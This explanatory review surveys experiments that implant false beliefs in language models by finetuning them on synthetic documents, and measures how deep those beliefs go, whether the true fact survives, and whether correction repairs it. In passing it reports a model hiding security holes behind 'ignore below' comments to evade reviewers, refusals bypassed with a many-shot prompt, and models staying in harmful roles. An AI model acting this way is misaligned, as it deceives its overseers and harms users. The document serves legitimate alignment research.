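Slocum and colleagues trained a truthfulness probe on 200 true and false statements about how to categorise things such as airlines and artists. They then turned multiple-choice questions about each implanted claim into pairs of statements, one for each answer. They counted a pair as evidence of belief only if the probe misclassified both statements. For the cake claim, the probe had to classify the 450°F statement as true and the 350°F statement as false.

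This happened at a high rate for all but the most egregious claims, so training had changed how the model represented the true fact as well as the false one. But the rate was also high in the prompted models, which abandoned the same claims under pressure. A standard probe therefore can't distinguish lasting belief from going along with an instruction. Adding the warning about false training lowered the readings more in the prompted models than in the trained ones, which fits the behavioural results.

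A stricter test checked whether *any* single direction in the model's activations could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. It used one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, implanted with 20 false and 20 true facts, and added 20 facts on which the model had received no new training. A probe was trained to tell true from false on 59 of these 60 subjects, then tested on the one left out. The implanted true facts serve as a matched control. Without them, the probe could succeed just by recognising what the model had recently learned from machine-written text.

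This adversarial probe identified most of the false claims, but it failed on every event after the knowledge cutoff and on three of the five before it. By this measure, the model represented the claims the probe missed in the same way as things it learned in its original training, or at least no linear probe could detect a difference that held across subjects.

A probe can detect an implanted claim even if the model believes it. When Slocum and colleagues broke the probe's direction down into more interpretable features, some related to false statements and hypothetical scenarios, as expected if the model had doubts. Others related to whether something was normal or surprising. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text, probably because the model that wrote them found the claims odd, and the probe may have picked up this difference in style. When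 asked whether they held any surprising beliefs, the trained models often named the implanted claim.

### Why Kansas is easier than gravity

The probability a model assigns to a false claim before training predicts fairly well whether it will come to believe the claim. Slocum and colleagues recorded the probability the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions, and this explained close to 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most of their measures. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were a weaker predictor.

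The loss alone would suggest the opposite, since unlikely statements change the weights *more*. A likelier reason is the amount of other knowledge that conflicts with the claim. If gravity weakens with distance r as 1/rⁿ, the time T that a planet on a circular orbit takes to go round the Sun follows

T ∝ r^((n + 1)/2)

Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. The real law, n = 2, correctly predicts that a Martian year lasts 1.52^1.5, or about 1.9, Earth years. An inverse cube law predicts 1.52², or about 2.3. A model that has learned the false law still has the real length of the Martian year, the orbits of the other planets and everything it has read about Newton, and each of these can lead it back to the true law. By contrast, very little else in the training data depends on how Kansas voted in August 2022.

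This would explain why the gravity model can apply the false equation in an exercise but gives it up in a direct comparison. The exercise requires only the equation, while the comparison also draws on related facts. This is an interpretation, and none of these experiments tested it by varying how much related knowledge a model had.

Training on more documents increases belief to some extent. Models usually came to believe the plausible claims after somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, while belief in egregious ones kept rising up to 40,000. Egregious claims also needed a greater variety of documents. One such claim was that programmers routinely skip any code marked with an "ignore below" comment. When Slocum and colleagues trained on 2,000 documents many times over instead of 40,000 once, belief in this claim fell from 80 to 50 per cent, but belief in the plausible claims did not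 fall.

### What makes a document persuasive

Slocum and colleagues tested which qualities of the documents matter by starting with a deliberately poor set and having Claude improve one quality at a time. Making the documents consistent with the universe context and stating the claim more directly both helped a lot. Making the documents more realistic helped much less.

Another experiment varied the diversity of the documents by changing how many different prompts were used to generate them, while keeping the total at 40,000. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions roughly as well as the others, but they were much worse at applying the claim to something else. This is probably because paraphrases present the claim only alongside the same few sentences, whereas recipes, safety manuals and equipment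 catalogues connect 450°F to many of the subjects it affects. A developer who tested such a model only with direct questions would miss this weakness.

Models learn even from documents they can recognise as artificial, so realism matters little. The original Llama rated many of the synthetic documents as obviously machine-written, yet training on them changed its answers. Slocum and colleagues then added a line to the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also listed the false parts. When they showed the model such a document and asked, it easily recognised that the contents were false. Training on the documents still implanted all but the egregious claims about as well as before. The source-monitoring account predicts this for a model. The result goes further than anything in the human experiments,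 because the warning accompanied the falsehood every time.

Slocum and colleagues found one kind of label that worked, a system prompt that gave the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true. They trained a model on conversations with this prompt, and when they removed it, the model no longer asserted the claims. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The prompt already made the false answers likely, so the loss was lower and training had less to change. The same instruction at the top of plain documents weakened belief but did not prevent it in every class.

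The apparent credibility of a source had little effect on belief. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the finished documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody in particular. Belief was the same in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic, so lower credibility may not have been the cause.

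This seems to conflict with a 2024 paper by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, which Slocum and colleagues cite as evidence that models can learn during training to trust reliable-looking documents more. The two findings are compatible if models learn to use source labels only when this lowers their loss. A label helps a model predict what comes next if texts with one kind of label usually agree with the rest of the training data and texts with another kind usually don't. In the synthetic documents, the claim was the same whoever made it, so the names didn't help with prediction. A fairer test would train a model on equal numbers of reputable sources that give 350°F and disreputable ones that give 450°F, and see which temperature it adopts. Slocum and colleagues did not run such a test. Their result shows that famous names do little to make a model believe a claim when nothing else in the new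 documents disputes it.

### What a sceptic can still deny

A model trained on the false Kansas result comes close to believing it by the working definition. It asserts the result, uses it, and sticks to it in an argument, and the standard probe classifies the result as true. A model trained on the inverse cube law meets the definition only partly, because it uses the law but doesn't defend it consistently. A sceptic can accept all of this evidence and still say that the model is playing a role.

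The post *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* gives some support to this objection. It reports that Llama 3.3 70B, after training on 10,000 documents containing a false claim about honey going bad, scored between 48 and 78 per cent on the four behavioural measures that Wang and colleagues had used. The original model, when only told to pretend that the claim was true, scored 100 per cent on all four and stayed at or near 100 when further instructions put pressure on it. A model that has been told to pretend can therefore score higher on these tests than one whose belief has changed.

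Slocum and colleagues tried a similar instruction and found that performance dropped when they also asked the model to scrutinise its reasoning. The two results conflict, perhaps because of how the prompts were worded. A better test may be whether a model still acts on the false claim when doing so would cause real harm, which these models have learned to avoid. When Slocum and colleagues ran this test, the model told to pretend returned to the truth much more often than the trained one did on subtle claims and events before the cutoff.

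Even this test is not decisive. The post describes a version in which a model was trained to believe that drinking undiluted bleach as a sports drink was a good idea, then tested with users who planned to do it. This did not separate the trained model from the others as hoped, though a researcher who commented on the post thought that the model had not learned the claim properly. The post also reports that R1, another reasoning model, went along with harmful requests inside a scenario explicitly labelled as fiction, so models can evidently stay in a role even when it leads to harm.

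There are better reasons to doubt that the trained models are only pretending. They have no instruction to stay in a role, and when Slocum and colleagues trained a model to pretend, it stopped making the false claims once the instruction was removed. Wang and colleagues also trained models on false information about dangerous subjects, such as how to make ricin, then got past their refusals with a prompt containing 400 examples of a model complying. The models almost always gave the false information. If they had merely been trained to hide the truth, we might expect them to have revealed it here.

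A model can still act on a claim that it identifies as false. Wang and colleagues trained a model on the claim about "ignore below" comments and then instructed it to hide security holes in code. It sometimes placed such comments above the holes, as if it expected reviewers to skip the code below. Yet when it saw the true and false accounts together, it almost always recognised the claim as false. Simply saying that this model does or doesn't believe the claim would be inaccurate, which is one reason to measure belief depth instead.

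A sceptic may also ask whether the truth can still be recovered from the weights, whatever the model says and does. Wang and colleagues propose a harder test of this, which is to train the model to tell its implanted beliefs from its genuine ones and see whether it can learn to. The adversarial probe is a limited version of that test because it searches for a single linear direction and leaves the weights unchanged, but most of the false claims already fail it.

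## Does the true fact survive, and can correction restore it?

The experiments on implanted facts mostly measured how firmly models held the false claim. They don't show whether that claim replaces the true fact or coexists with it. The answer matters for honesty, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues link continued belief in the true fact to misalignment on other subjects.

### How quickly answers flip

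In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) looked for the illusory truth effect in language models. They took trivia questions from a standard list that psychologists use, added items from mathematics, chemistry and translation, and paired each fact with a plausible false version, such as Marseille being the capital of France. They then continued pretraining four versions of Qwen, with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights, on texts about 52 of these facts. The texts were in five styles, from social media posts to academic prose, and 10, 50, 90 or 100 per cent of them were false.

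When half the texts were false, most of the models gave the false answer more than 60 per cent of the time. When 90 or 100 per cent of the texts were false, the rate was between 79 and 91 per cent. Larger models were not consistently more resistant, and the largest had the highest rate when nearly all the texts were false. The results for the smallest share of false texts are less certain. The paper's first version reports false answers on 21 to 28 per cent of questions across the four model sizes, but the February 2026 version reports only 8 per cent for the model with 3 billion weights.

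Individual answers tended to flip abruptly between one saved copy of the model and the next. Some flipped within the first 100 updates, or about 100,000 tokens. By then the largest model, trained only on falsehoods, was giving 25 as the product of 5 and 6. An abrupt flip can come from a gradual change in the scores the model gives to each answer. The model writes whichever answer scores higher, so the true answer can lose nearly all of its lead before one more small update changes the output.

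As the share of false texts rose, the proportion of the 3-billion-weight model's answers that matched neither the true answer nor the false one fell from 35 to 15 per cent. This drop doesn't show that the training overwrote the facts, because a model that kept both answers would also consistently give one of them if it was much stronger than the other. Churina and colleagues first took the drop as a sign of overwriting, since the model seemed settled on an answer rather than confused.

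The paper's examples suggest that the model retained some of the truth. Its answer to the direct question about the hockey puck flipped only when all the texts were false, whereas its answer to a fill-in-the-blank version flipped when 10 per cent were. Several answers listed as flipped also describe a puck accurately, for instance as "a small, hard disc made of vulcanized rubber".

### Where the change appears inside the model

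To find out which layers had changed, Churina and colleagues used the logit lens. A model normally converts activations into scores for each possible next token only after its last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the activations of an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. For each layer l, they compared the scores of the two answers:

d_l = score_l(true answer) − score_l(false answer)

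One question was which animal runs fastest, and the false texts gave the tiger as the answer. In the 36-layer, 3-billion-parameter model, the cheetah still scored 2 or 3 units higher than the tiger as late as layer 24. This lead fell sharply from layer 26, crossed zero around layer 28 and ended at −11.5, favouring the tiger. In a copy saved early in training, it ended at +4.5, favouring the cheetah.

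The final layer showed a similar pattern across all 52 questions. The average difference was −7.3 when all the texts were false, −4.5 when 90 per cent were and −1.5 when 50 per cent were, and it stayed positive at 10 per cent. Churina and colleagues argue that overwriting would have damaged every layer equally. They infer that the model still retrieves the right answer but fails to carry it through to the output.

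The evidence for this account of the cheetah is weaker than it looks, though the account is reasonable. Before the first layer, both copies of the model already favoured the cheetah by about 18 units. At that stage, the activation the lens reads depends only on the last token of the prompt, so this preference can't come from knowledge about animals. Averaged over all the questions, layers 1 to 27 stayed within about one unit of zero both before and after the training, so they favoured neither answer. A separate comparison of how the two copies represent the same inputs found large changes in both the earliest and the last layers.

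Churina and colleagues also tried to reverse the flips by copying activations from a clean model into the falsely trained one as it answered. This moved the model towards the truth on up to 56.8 per cent of questions, so in many cases the later layers can still turn clean activations into the right answer. But those activations came from the clean model, so the experiment can't show that the falsely trained one still had the same information. Retraining on clean texts would be a better test of recovery. The workshop abstract of *Layer of Truth* lists this as a planned measurement but gives no result.

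### Does the model still register the claim as false?

Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs that a model internally rejects a claim while going along with it. They used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The logit lens assumes that a middle layer encodes words in the same way as the last one, which is often wrong. The Jacobian lens first translates between the two. It estimates how a small change in the middle layer's activations would alter the final ones, and stores the result as a matrix J. For an activation h, the readout is then

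token scores = U · norm(J h)

where norm rescales the numbers and U is the model's usual conversion from final activations to tokens. In plain words, the lens shows which words an activation is pushing the model towards, even if the model never writes them.

Sutradhar and Roger put a claim in the prompt. They looked at the top ten tokens just after the model had read the claim and counted how many were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese.

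| Model | Claim in the prompt | Falsity words in the top ten, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | False | 0.534 |
| Original Qwen model | True | 0.007 |
| Model trained on one false claim | That claim | 0.006 |
| Model trained on one false claim | False claims implanted in other models | 0.324 |

So a model trained on a false claim registers it much as the original model registers a true one. But the last row shows that it also objects less to falsehoods it was never trained on. That makes it possible to split the drop in two, as with a matched control:

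0.006 − 0.534 = (0.324 − 0.534) + (0.006 − 0.324)

−0.528 = −0.210 − 0.318

By this rough calculation, about 40 per cent of the drop comes from the model becoming less likely to call things false in general, and the rest is specific to the implanted claim. Another test also suggests a general effect. The original model gave invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, less than a 1 per cent probability of being real, while models trained on a single false claim gave them 34 per cent on average.

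The lens readings are evidence against the idea that a trained model repeats the false claim while internally rejecting it. They can't show whether the false claim replaced the true fact or the model kept both, because the lens detects doubt about the false claim, not whether the model still stores the true fact. A model that kept both without registering a conflict between them might give the same reading as one that lost the true fact.

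Sutradhar and Roger mainly tried to build a single model that would believe any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on documents about many false facts, putting each document's fact in the tag before it, then tested it on new facts. The original model acted on a tagged claim without mentioning where it came from in 9 per cent of answers to simple questions. This rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. After training, tagged falsehoods scored 0.013 on the Jacobian lens, about the same as tagged truths at 0.010. The result held when they fitted a new lens to each trained model, so a change in how the model encodes information probably doesn't explain it.

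The model still sometimes wrote that "the provided facts" supported its answer, as if it were following an instruction. Sutradhar and Roger therefore added reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for using the claim without ever mentioning the tag. This made their main measure of belief less trustworthy, for reasons that a simple example can show. Suppose that a model which believes a claim fails to mention the tag 90 per cent of the time, and one that is only following instructions fails to mention it 10 per cent of the time. Not mentioning the tag is then nine times as likely from a believer:

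0.9 / 0.1 = 9

If training with reward makes both models omit it 90 per cent of the time, the ratio becomes 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and an omission doesn't help us distinguish the two models.

Something like this happened in their early attempts. In one run, the model almost stopped writing out its reasoning, and its measured belief rate reached 100 per cent. The lens readings are better evidence because no reward depended on them, though they are not reliable for individual claims. In the model with the extra reinforcement learning, claims with higher falsity readings were less likely to survive two rebuttals from the user (a rank correlation of −0.37), but the model without it showed no such relation.

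### Direct answers and decisions

The best evidence that the true fact survives comes from Tian and Rizoiu and their capital-guessing game. Each of the eight city cards has a code of seven binary digits. For each digit, the model says whether the capital is among the four cities that have a 1 in that position. A fixed rule then picks the city whose code best matches the seven answers. Any two codes differ in exactly four positions, so only four of the questions separate Paris from Berlin. If k of those four answers favour Berlin, and the model makes e errors on the other three questions, then

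distance to Paris = k + e

distance to Berlin = (4 − k) + e

Berlin beats Paris only if k is 3 or 4, and ties with it if k is 2. An occasional wrong answer therefore doesn't change the result of the game, but a consistent change of belief does.

Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each affected country, and trained matched copies on true statements. They ran each comparison five times.

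| Model | False capital preferred when asked directly (%) | False capital picked in the game, true → false training (%) | True capital picked in the game, true → false training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 → 21.3 | 56.5 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 → 5.6 | 88.7 → 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2 | 1.8 → 4.9 | 91.4 → 87.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4 | 2.4 → 6.8 | 84.7 → 79.2 |
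| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4 | 1.1 → 2.8 | 95.8 → 88.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6 | 3.1 → 13.4 | 88.1 → 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6 | 0.3 → 2.7 | 99.4 → 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear 48B | 95.8 | 2.6 → 6.4 | 84.2 → 78.9 |

The false capital won almost every direct comparison, but false training raised its share of game choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Qwen3.5 picked the true capital in 96.1 per cent of games, which would be very unlikely if the training had overwritten it. The results fit much better with the model retaining both capitals, since its choice between them depends on the form of the question.

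The game's tolerance for errors explains only part of the gap. In the smallest model, the false capital won 100 per cent of direct comparisons and 94.5 per cent of choices among eight named cities, but only 42.4 per cent of single yes-or-no questions that separated it from the true one. Most of the gap therefore appears as soon as the model has to judge a group of cities instead of naming one. If q is the chance that a separating answer favours the false capital, and the four answers are independent, then

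P(k ≥ 3) = 4q³(1 − q) + q⁴

The formula gives 21 per cent for q = 0.424, and 6 or 7 per cent for the truthfully trained model's rate of 27 to 29 per cent. Both are close to the game results, although the formula leaves out ties and the other six cities.

One objection is that the training texts for at least the two smallest Qwen models also included 465 true statements about each country, so training kept reinforcing the true answer. Two of Tian and Rizoiu's other experiments partly answer this objection. In one, false statements replaced all the true ones, and the models still picked the true capital in 81.1 to 93.5 per cent of games.

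In the other, they removed the true statements and computed the loss only on the answers. The model with 1.5 billion weights then answered all 55 direct prompts with the false capital, including 11 that supplied the right answer. But it rejected all 11 false statements when asked whether they were true. This resembles the biased answering that McCloskey and Zaragoza described in people.

Training can harm a fact even when the model still passes a direct test of it. After training on 500 false statements per country, the two smallest Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when tested directly. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smallest model's correct choice became the false capital, and for 12 of 18 such games in the next size up. Two truthfully trained copies differed in this way in an average of only 3 games for the smallest model and 1.5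 for the next. In the smallest model, the false statements shifted decisions by 6.1 points for facts that passed the direct test and 6.6 points for facts that failed. These estimates are imprecise, but they show no sign that a correct direct answer protects the decision.

Models also made more errors that involved neither capital. After false training, Gemma picked the true capital 26.4 points less often but the false one only 10.3 points more often. Conflicting beliefs can produce such errors. If the four answers that distinguish Paris from Berlin are split evenly between them, and the model gets one other question wrong, a third city can match the answers better than either. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy fell only on questions that distinguished the two capitals, as it should if conflicting beliefs cause these errors. In a one-run Gemma experiment with fewer false statements, accuracy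 fell on the other questions too, so false training had also made that model worse at the task.

### What happened to general knowledge

Tian and Rizoiu's Qwen model lost 4.39 points on the general exam after training on false capitals, but the matched true control showed that only 0.31 of those points were due to the capitals being false. They repeated the comparison with texts that put the spleen on the wrong side of the body. The model trained on these texts lost 8.0 points, only 0.21 more than a copy trained on the spleen's true position, so almost all of the loss again came from the training itself rather than the false content. On the 135 anatomy questions, the original model got 106 right, the copy trained on the true position 84, and the copy trained on the false position 85.

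The exam was a poor test of the false belief. Training had reversed the model's preference on all 12 targeted questions about the spleen's position, yet the model still answered both exam questions about that position correctly. Only six of the exam's 14,042 questions mentioned the spleen. The small average difference is also the net result of larger changes in both directions. In the experiment on capitals, the truthfully trained copy alone answered 768 questions correctly, and the falsely trained copy alone answered 724 others correctly.

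In Churina and colleagues' study, a model lost nearly as much common sense when trained without false texts as with them, although they attribute the loss to the false texts. The 3-billion-weight model originally scored 0.529 on a test of choosing sensible endings for short descriptions. After training that included false texts, its lowest scores were between 0.353 and 0.363, a fall of about 0.17. After the same amount of training on texts without planted falsehoods, the score fell by 0.15 to 0.17. Long training on a narrow set of texts seems to cause most of the damage in both studies.

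That damage can even leave a false answer in place while destroying related skills, such as the ability to explain it. Early in training, Churina and colleagues' models could fluently justify a false answer. Later in training, when asked for its reasoning, a model that had named Marseille as the French capital produced a rambling post asking for travel tips.

### What training on the truth repairs

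A delay improved people's memory of the original faces, and the closest equivalent for a model is further training on other subjects. This training didn't bring back the true answers. Tian and Rizoiu gave falsely trained Qwen models 2,048 more updates on geography texts that left out the affected countries, and the number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. After similar training on fresh texts, Llama still asserted the false capital for 11 of 12 countries and Gemma for all 12.

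Training on the true statements quickly restored the correct direct answers. In the experiment where false statements had replaced all the true ones, the models preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100 per cent of comparisons after 2,048 updates of this training. But they picked it in only 10.8 per cent of games, below the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. Models that had only ever seen true statements picked it in 88.4 per cent of games after the same training.

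The correction appears to have made much worse a set of decisions that were mostly right. Before it, the models picked the true capital in 81.1 to 93.5 per cent of games despite their false training. Tian and Rizoiu interpret the result differently, concluding that correction restores the fact but not the decisions built on it.

To check that this wasn't just an effect of extra training, Tian and Rizoiu compared correction with an equal amount of training on other texts:

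Δ = (corrected − other texts, after false training) − (corrected − other texts, after true training)

Δ was −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 percentage points in the three runs, so the loss depended on the earlier false training as well as on the correction.

The continued influence effect doesn't describe this result well. A model that behaved like the readers in the warehouse fire study would answer "Paris" but pick Berlin in the game. The corrected models picked the false capital in only 25 of 825 games, when random choice would have produced about 103. Their answers to the yes-or-no questions had become almost unrelated to the correct ones. They answered "true" to 50.1 per cent of the questions where that was correct and to 49.0 per cent of those where it wasn't. Even when both capitals were in the same group, so that either belief led to the same answer, they were right only 39.1 per cent of the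 time.

Part of the reason may be that the models trained on true statements had almost nothing to learn from the correction, which is a common weakness of true controls. The models trained on false statements had to reverse what they had just learned, and changing the same associations twice may have damaged their ability to judge groups of cities. If so, the damage would be due more to repeated revision than to falsehood. Nobody has tested this by teaching a model a new true fact and then changing it back.

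The result also depends heavily on the set-up. Tian and Rizoiu tried nine combinations of model and subject. In six, the model failed the game before any false training, and the truthfully trained models stayed competent throughout in only one of the other three. Correction did far less harm when Tian and Rizoiu added false statements beside the true ones instead of replacing them. Accuracy in the game fell from 88.8 to 82.7 per cent, and Δ was positive in some runs and negative in others.

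The falsehood still left a trace in those models. After correction, the true capital's lead over the false one was only 4.5 to 5.1 log units per token, compared with 12.9 to 16.8 in models that had never learned the falsehood. When told to use the false capital, the corrected models also picked it more often, on 125 of 165 boards compared with 72 for the truthfully trained models. The false version therefore seems to survive correction alongside the true one, as the true one had survived the false training.

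A stricter test of overwriting is whether relearning the true fact takes as much training as learning a new one. In the experiment that kept the true statements, all 165 direct comparisons favoured the true capital after 512 updates of correction. Tian and Rizoiu did not measure how many updates the model would need to learn an unfamiliar capital, so it is unclear whether 512 is fast.

### A story that outlasts its number

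Real misinformation usually differs from the truth by more than one word. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken some form of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained small Qwen models on the posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral texts, then asked them for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. The posts made up only 1.76 per cent of the training text.

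Models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for the neutral texts. Thirteen of the 15 answered prompts that hadn't mentioned arson. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure 183, and others put the number of arrests at 13 or 133, so searching the answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false ones.

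Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the legal wording in the posts separately to find out which part the models learned the false story from. The table shows how often the models said that people had been arrested for arson, out of 12 answers in each condition.

| Number in the texts | "Charged over alleged deliberately lit fires" | "Arrested for arson" |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0% | 58.3% |
| 183 | 0% | 66.7% |

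Models learned the story from the wording, almost regardless of the number. When texts gave 183 with the accurate wording, models learned the number but not the story. Tian and Rizoiu compare this with fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people remember the gist of something for longer than its exact details.

Another of their results supports that comparison more weakly. When asked how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, the models trained on false posts answered 183 less often as training went on, falling from 22 of 48 replies to 3. But their numbers stayed large, and they made slightly more errors when judging whether the figure exceeded 50 or 100, rising from 78 to 86 out of 96. Tian and Rizoiu take this to mean that the models remembered that the number was large. Yet errors rose even more in the models trained on neutral texts, from 55 to 68, so the posts can't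 explain the increase. They may still explain why the models trained on them made more errors at the end.

These results don't show whether a falsehood overwrites the truth, because the models had learned little of the truth to begin with. No model in any condition gave the correct figure of 24 by the end. The results also don't show continued influence, where a falsehood still affects answers after it has been corrected, because the corrected posts replaced the false ones instead of following them. Like a human witness, a model can learn what a report implies without retaining its details.

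### Corrections in the prompt

A user can also correct a model without training it, by putting the right information in the prompt. When Tian and Rizoiu supplied the correct legal categories, the arrest claim disappeared from all 12 answers by the models trained on false posts, though three still gave a wrong number of charges. In a small trial with one of the corrected capital models, supplying the true capital raised its score from 43 of 55 games to all 55, while an irrelevant fact raised it only to 44.

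Correcting the model in the prompt works partly because models tend to accept what a correction asserts. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) examines 115 cases in which a model had adopted a false claim. A true correction without evidence produced the right answer in 108 of them. When the correction was false, the model gave the right answer in only 24 of the 115 cases, even with verified evidence for the truth added. A correction in the prompt is therefore a convenient fix for someone who already knows the answer, but it gives little protection to a user who has the fact wrong.

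## Does one false fact disturb a model's other beliefs?

A change in one belief should change some others. Someone who learns that astronomers have found a new planet should expect new textbooks, and so should a model that really believes in the planet. But training a model on a false claim can also do harm by changing its unrelated beliefs or weakening its general ability to tell what is true.

Probability theory gives a rough way to tell sensible spread from leakage. Let R be the implanted claim and B some other statement. If training changes only the model's confidence in R, its confidence in B should change by

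ΔP(B) = [P(B | R) − P(B | not R)] × ΔP(R)

Suppose a model assigns new textbooks a probability of 0.9 if there is a new planet and 0.5 if there isn't. If training raises the probability it assigns to the planet from 0.1 to 0.9, the probability it assigns to new textbooks should rise by (0.9 − 0.5) × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.32. Whether sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins doesn't depend on whether there is a new planet, so the model's answer to that question shouldn't change, and any change is leakage.

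### Spread to neighbouring beliefs

A researcher writing on LessWrong used truthfulness probes to look for both effects, in the same experiments in which true and false statements became harder to separate after training on false facts. The researcher trained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights on one of three claims: some bad advice about baking cakes, the discovery of a dwarf planet in 2024, or that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where one is. For each claim, the researcher probed 20 statements that it should make more likely, 20 negations of such statements and 20 unrelated statements. The table gives the average probe score before training and the change afterwards.

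| Model and claim | The claim itself | Its consequences | Negated consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, cakes | 0.27, +0.53 | 0.48, +0.27 | 0.40, −0.06 |
| 3B, dwarf planet | 0.94, +0.05 | 0.82, +0.05 | 0.38, 0 |
| 3B, mathematics | 0.68, +0.21 | 0.64, +0.10 | 0.59, −0.22 |
| 8B, cakes | 0.09, +0.38 | 0.47, −0.02 | 0.40, −0.05 |
| 8B, dwarf planet | 0.85, +0.09 | 0.68, −0.06 | 0.29, −0.03 |
| 8B, mathematics | 0.40, +0.54 | 0.44, +0.16 | 0.54, −0.26 |

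The smaller model raised its scores for the consequences of every false claim, but it also changed its scores for unrelated statements. The larger model mostly kept its scores for unrelated statements the same, and it raised its scores for consequences only with the mathematics claim. Little can be concluded from the planet results, because both models scored the discovery as probably true before any training.

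Even when the training changed a model's related beliefs, it didn't change them coherently. A model that becomes more confident in a statement should become less confident in its negation by the same amount. After the cake training, the smaller model's confidence in the consequences rose by 0.27, but its confidence in their negations fell by only 0.06.

Related beliefs changed even when the model had been confident in them before training. Consequences that started with low scores rose most, and those that started with high scores fell most. The rank correlation between starting score and change was −0.67 for the consequences and −0.39 for the negations. Some of this is expected, since a score near 1 can hardly rise and random error tends to pull extreme scores towards the middle. But random error should affect unrelated statements too, and they showed no such trend. These figures are rough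 because each set had only 20 statements, all written by a language model.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports even less spread. Training models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed their attitudes on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in later tasks. Slocum and colleagues did see models use implanted claims in later tasks, though the researchers chose tasks whose answers depended on the claim.

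### Words in the wrong places

Leakage is easier to see in single words. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained a model on a short text that included the claim that people associate joy with the color vermilion. Afterwards the model wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion", and it used the word to describe sand and human skin too. They call this priming, after the psychological finding that encountering one thing affects how people respond to a related one soon afterwards.

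They wrote 1,320 such texts with the help of a language model. Each contained one of 12 keywords, which were colors, places, jobs or foods, and the texts ranged from plain true statements through exaggerations and falsehoods to scrambled words. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each text, slipping it into 20 to 40 successive batches of ordinary training data. Then they measured how much more likely the keyword had become after prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is":

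priming = average of P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt)

Of the properties measured before training, the probability the model gave to the keyword in its place in the text best predicted priming. The keyword leaked into other contexts when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and hardly did otherwise. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Three exposures to the text were enough to produce it, even with 20 batches between exposures. Priming was much weaker for prompts on other themes, such as countries or jobs after a text about a color.

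Falsity matters here only to the extent that it makes a text surprising. By this measure, a true statement should affect a model's other beliefs as much as an equally surprising false one.

Surprising words may cause more priming because training has to raise their log-probability more, and the larger change could also affect similar prompts. Bringing a word's probability close to 1 takes an increase in log-probability of about 11.5 if the word starts at 0.00001, compared with 2.3 if it starts at 0.1. If so, priming should increase as the model memorises the text better. It did in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma, and Sun and colleagues say they still do not know the mechanism.

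The score is also a ratio, which can make small effects look large. A word that becomes a hundred times more likely may only have gone from one in a million to one in ten thousand.

Two remedies reduced priming without stopping the model from learning the text. One is to rewrite the text so that intermediate ideas lead up to the surprising word. For instance, a text might mention a bright red pigment before it names vermilion, which makes the word less surprising. Sun and colleagues tried this on the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, and the median priming score fell by 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and by about 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama. This is also the best evidence that surprise causes priming, because the rewriting made the word less surprising but kept the content. Paraphrasing the texts or adding logical consequences to them reduced priming less.

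They found the other remedy by accident. When they cancelled the largest 8 per cent of the changes that training had made to the weights, median priming in PaLM 2 fell by 96 per cent. The model still remembered the text, and it predicted ordinary Wikipedia text no worse than before. Nobody has explained why the largest changes account for so much of the priming.

### Traces of the topic in unrelated text

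A model can also carry its training topic around without mentioning it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces in activation differences*, ran ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

δ = average of (h_trained − h_original)

They took the average at the middle layer over 10,000 texts, separately for each of the first five token positions. None of the texts was related to the training topic, so one might expect δ to contain only noise.

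The activation difference, δ, contained information about the training topic. When they translated δ into words for a model trained on false baking advice, the top results included "Culinary" and "masterful". When they added a multiple of δ to the model's activations and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write a cake-baking method. They tested 33 models, 20 of them trained on false facts, and gave the results to another language model to guess what each had been trained on. It identified the general subject for 91 per cent of the models with at most five questions, compared with 39 per cent without the activation differences, even with 50 questions.

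Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by expecting cakes all the time. To test this, they put the original model's value back along the direction of the trace and left the rest of each activation alone:

h_new = h_trained + P(h_original − h_trained)

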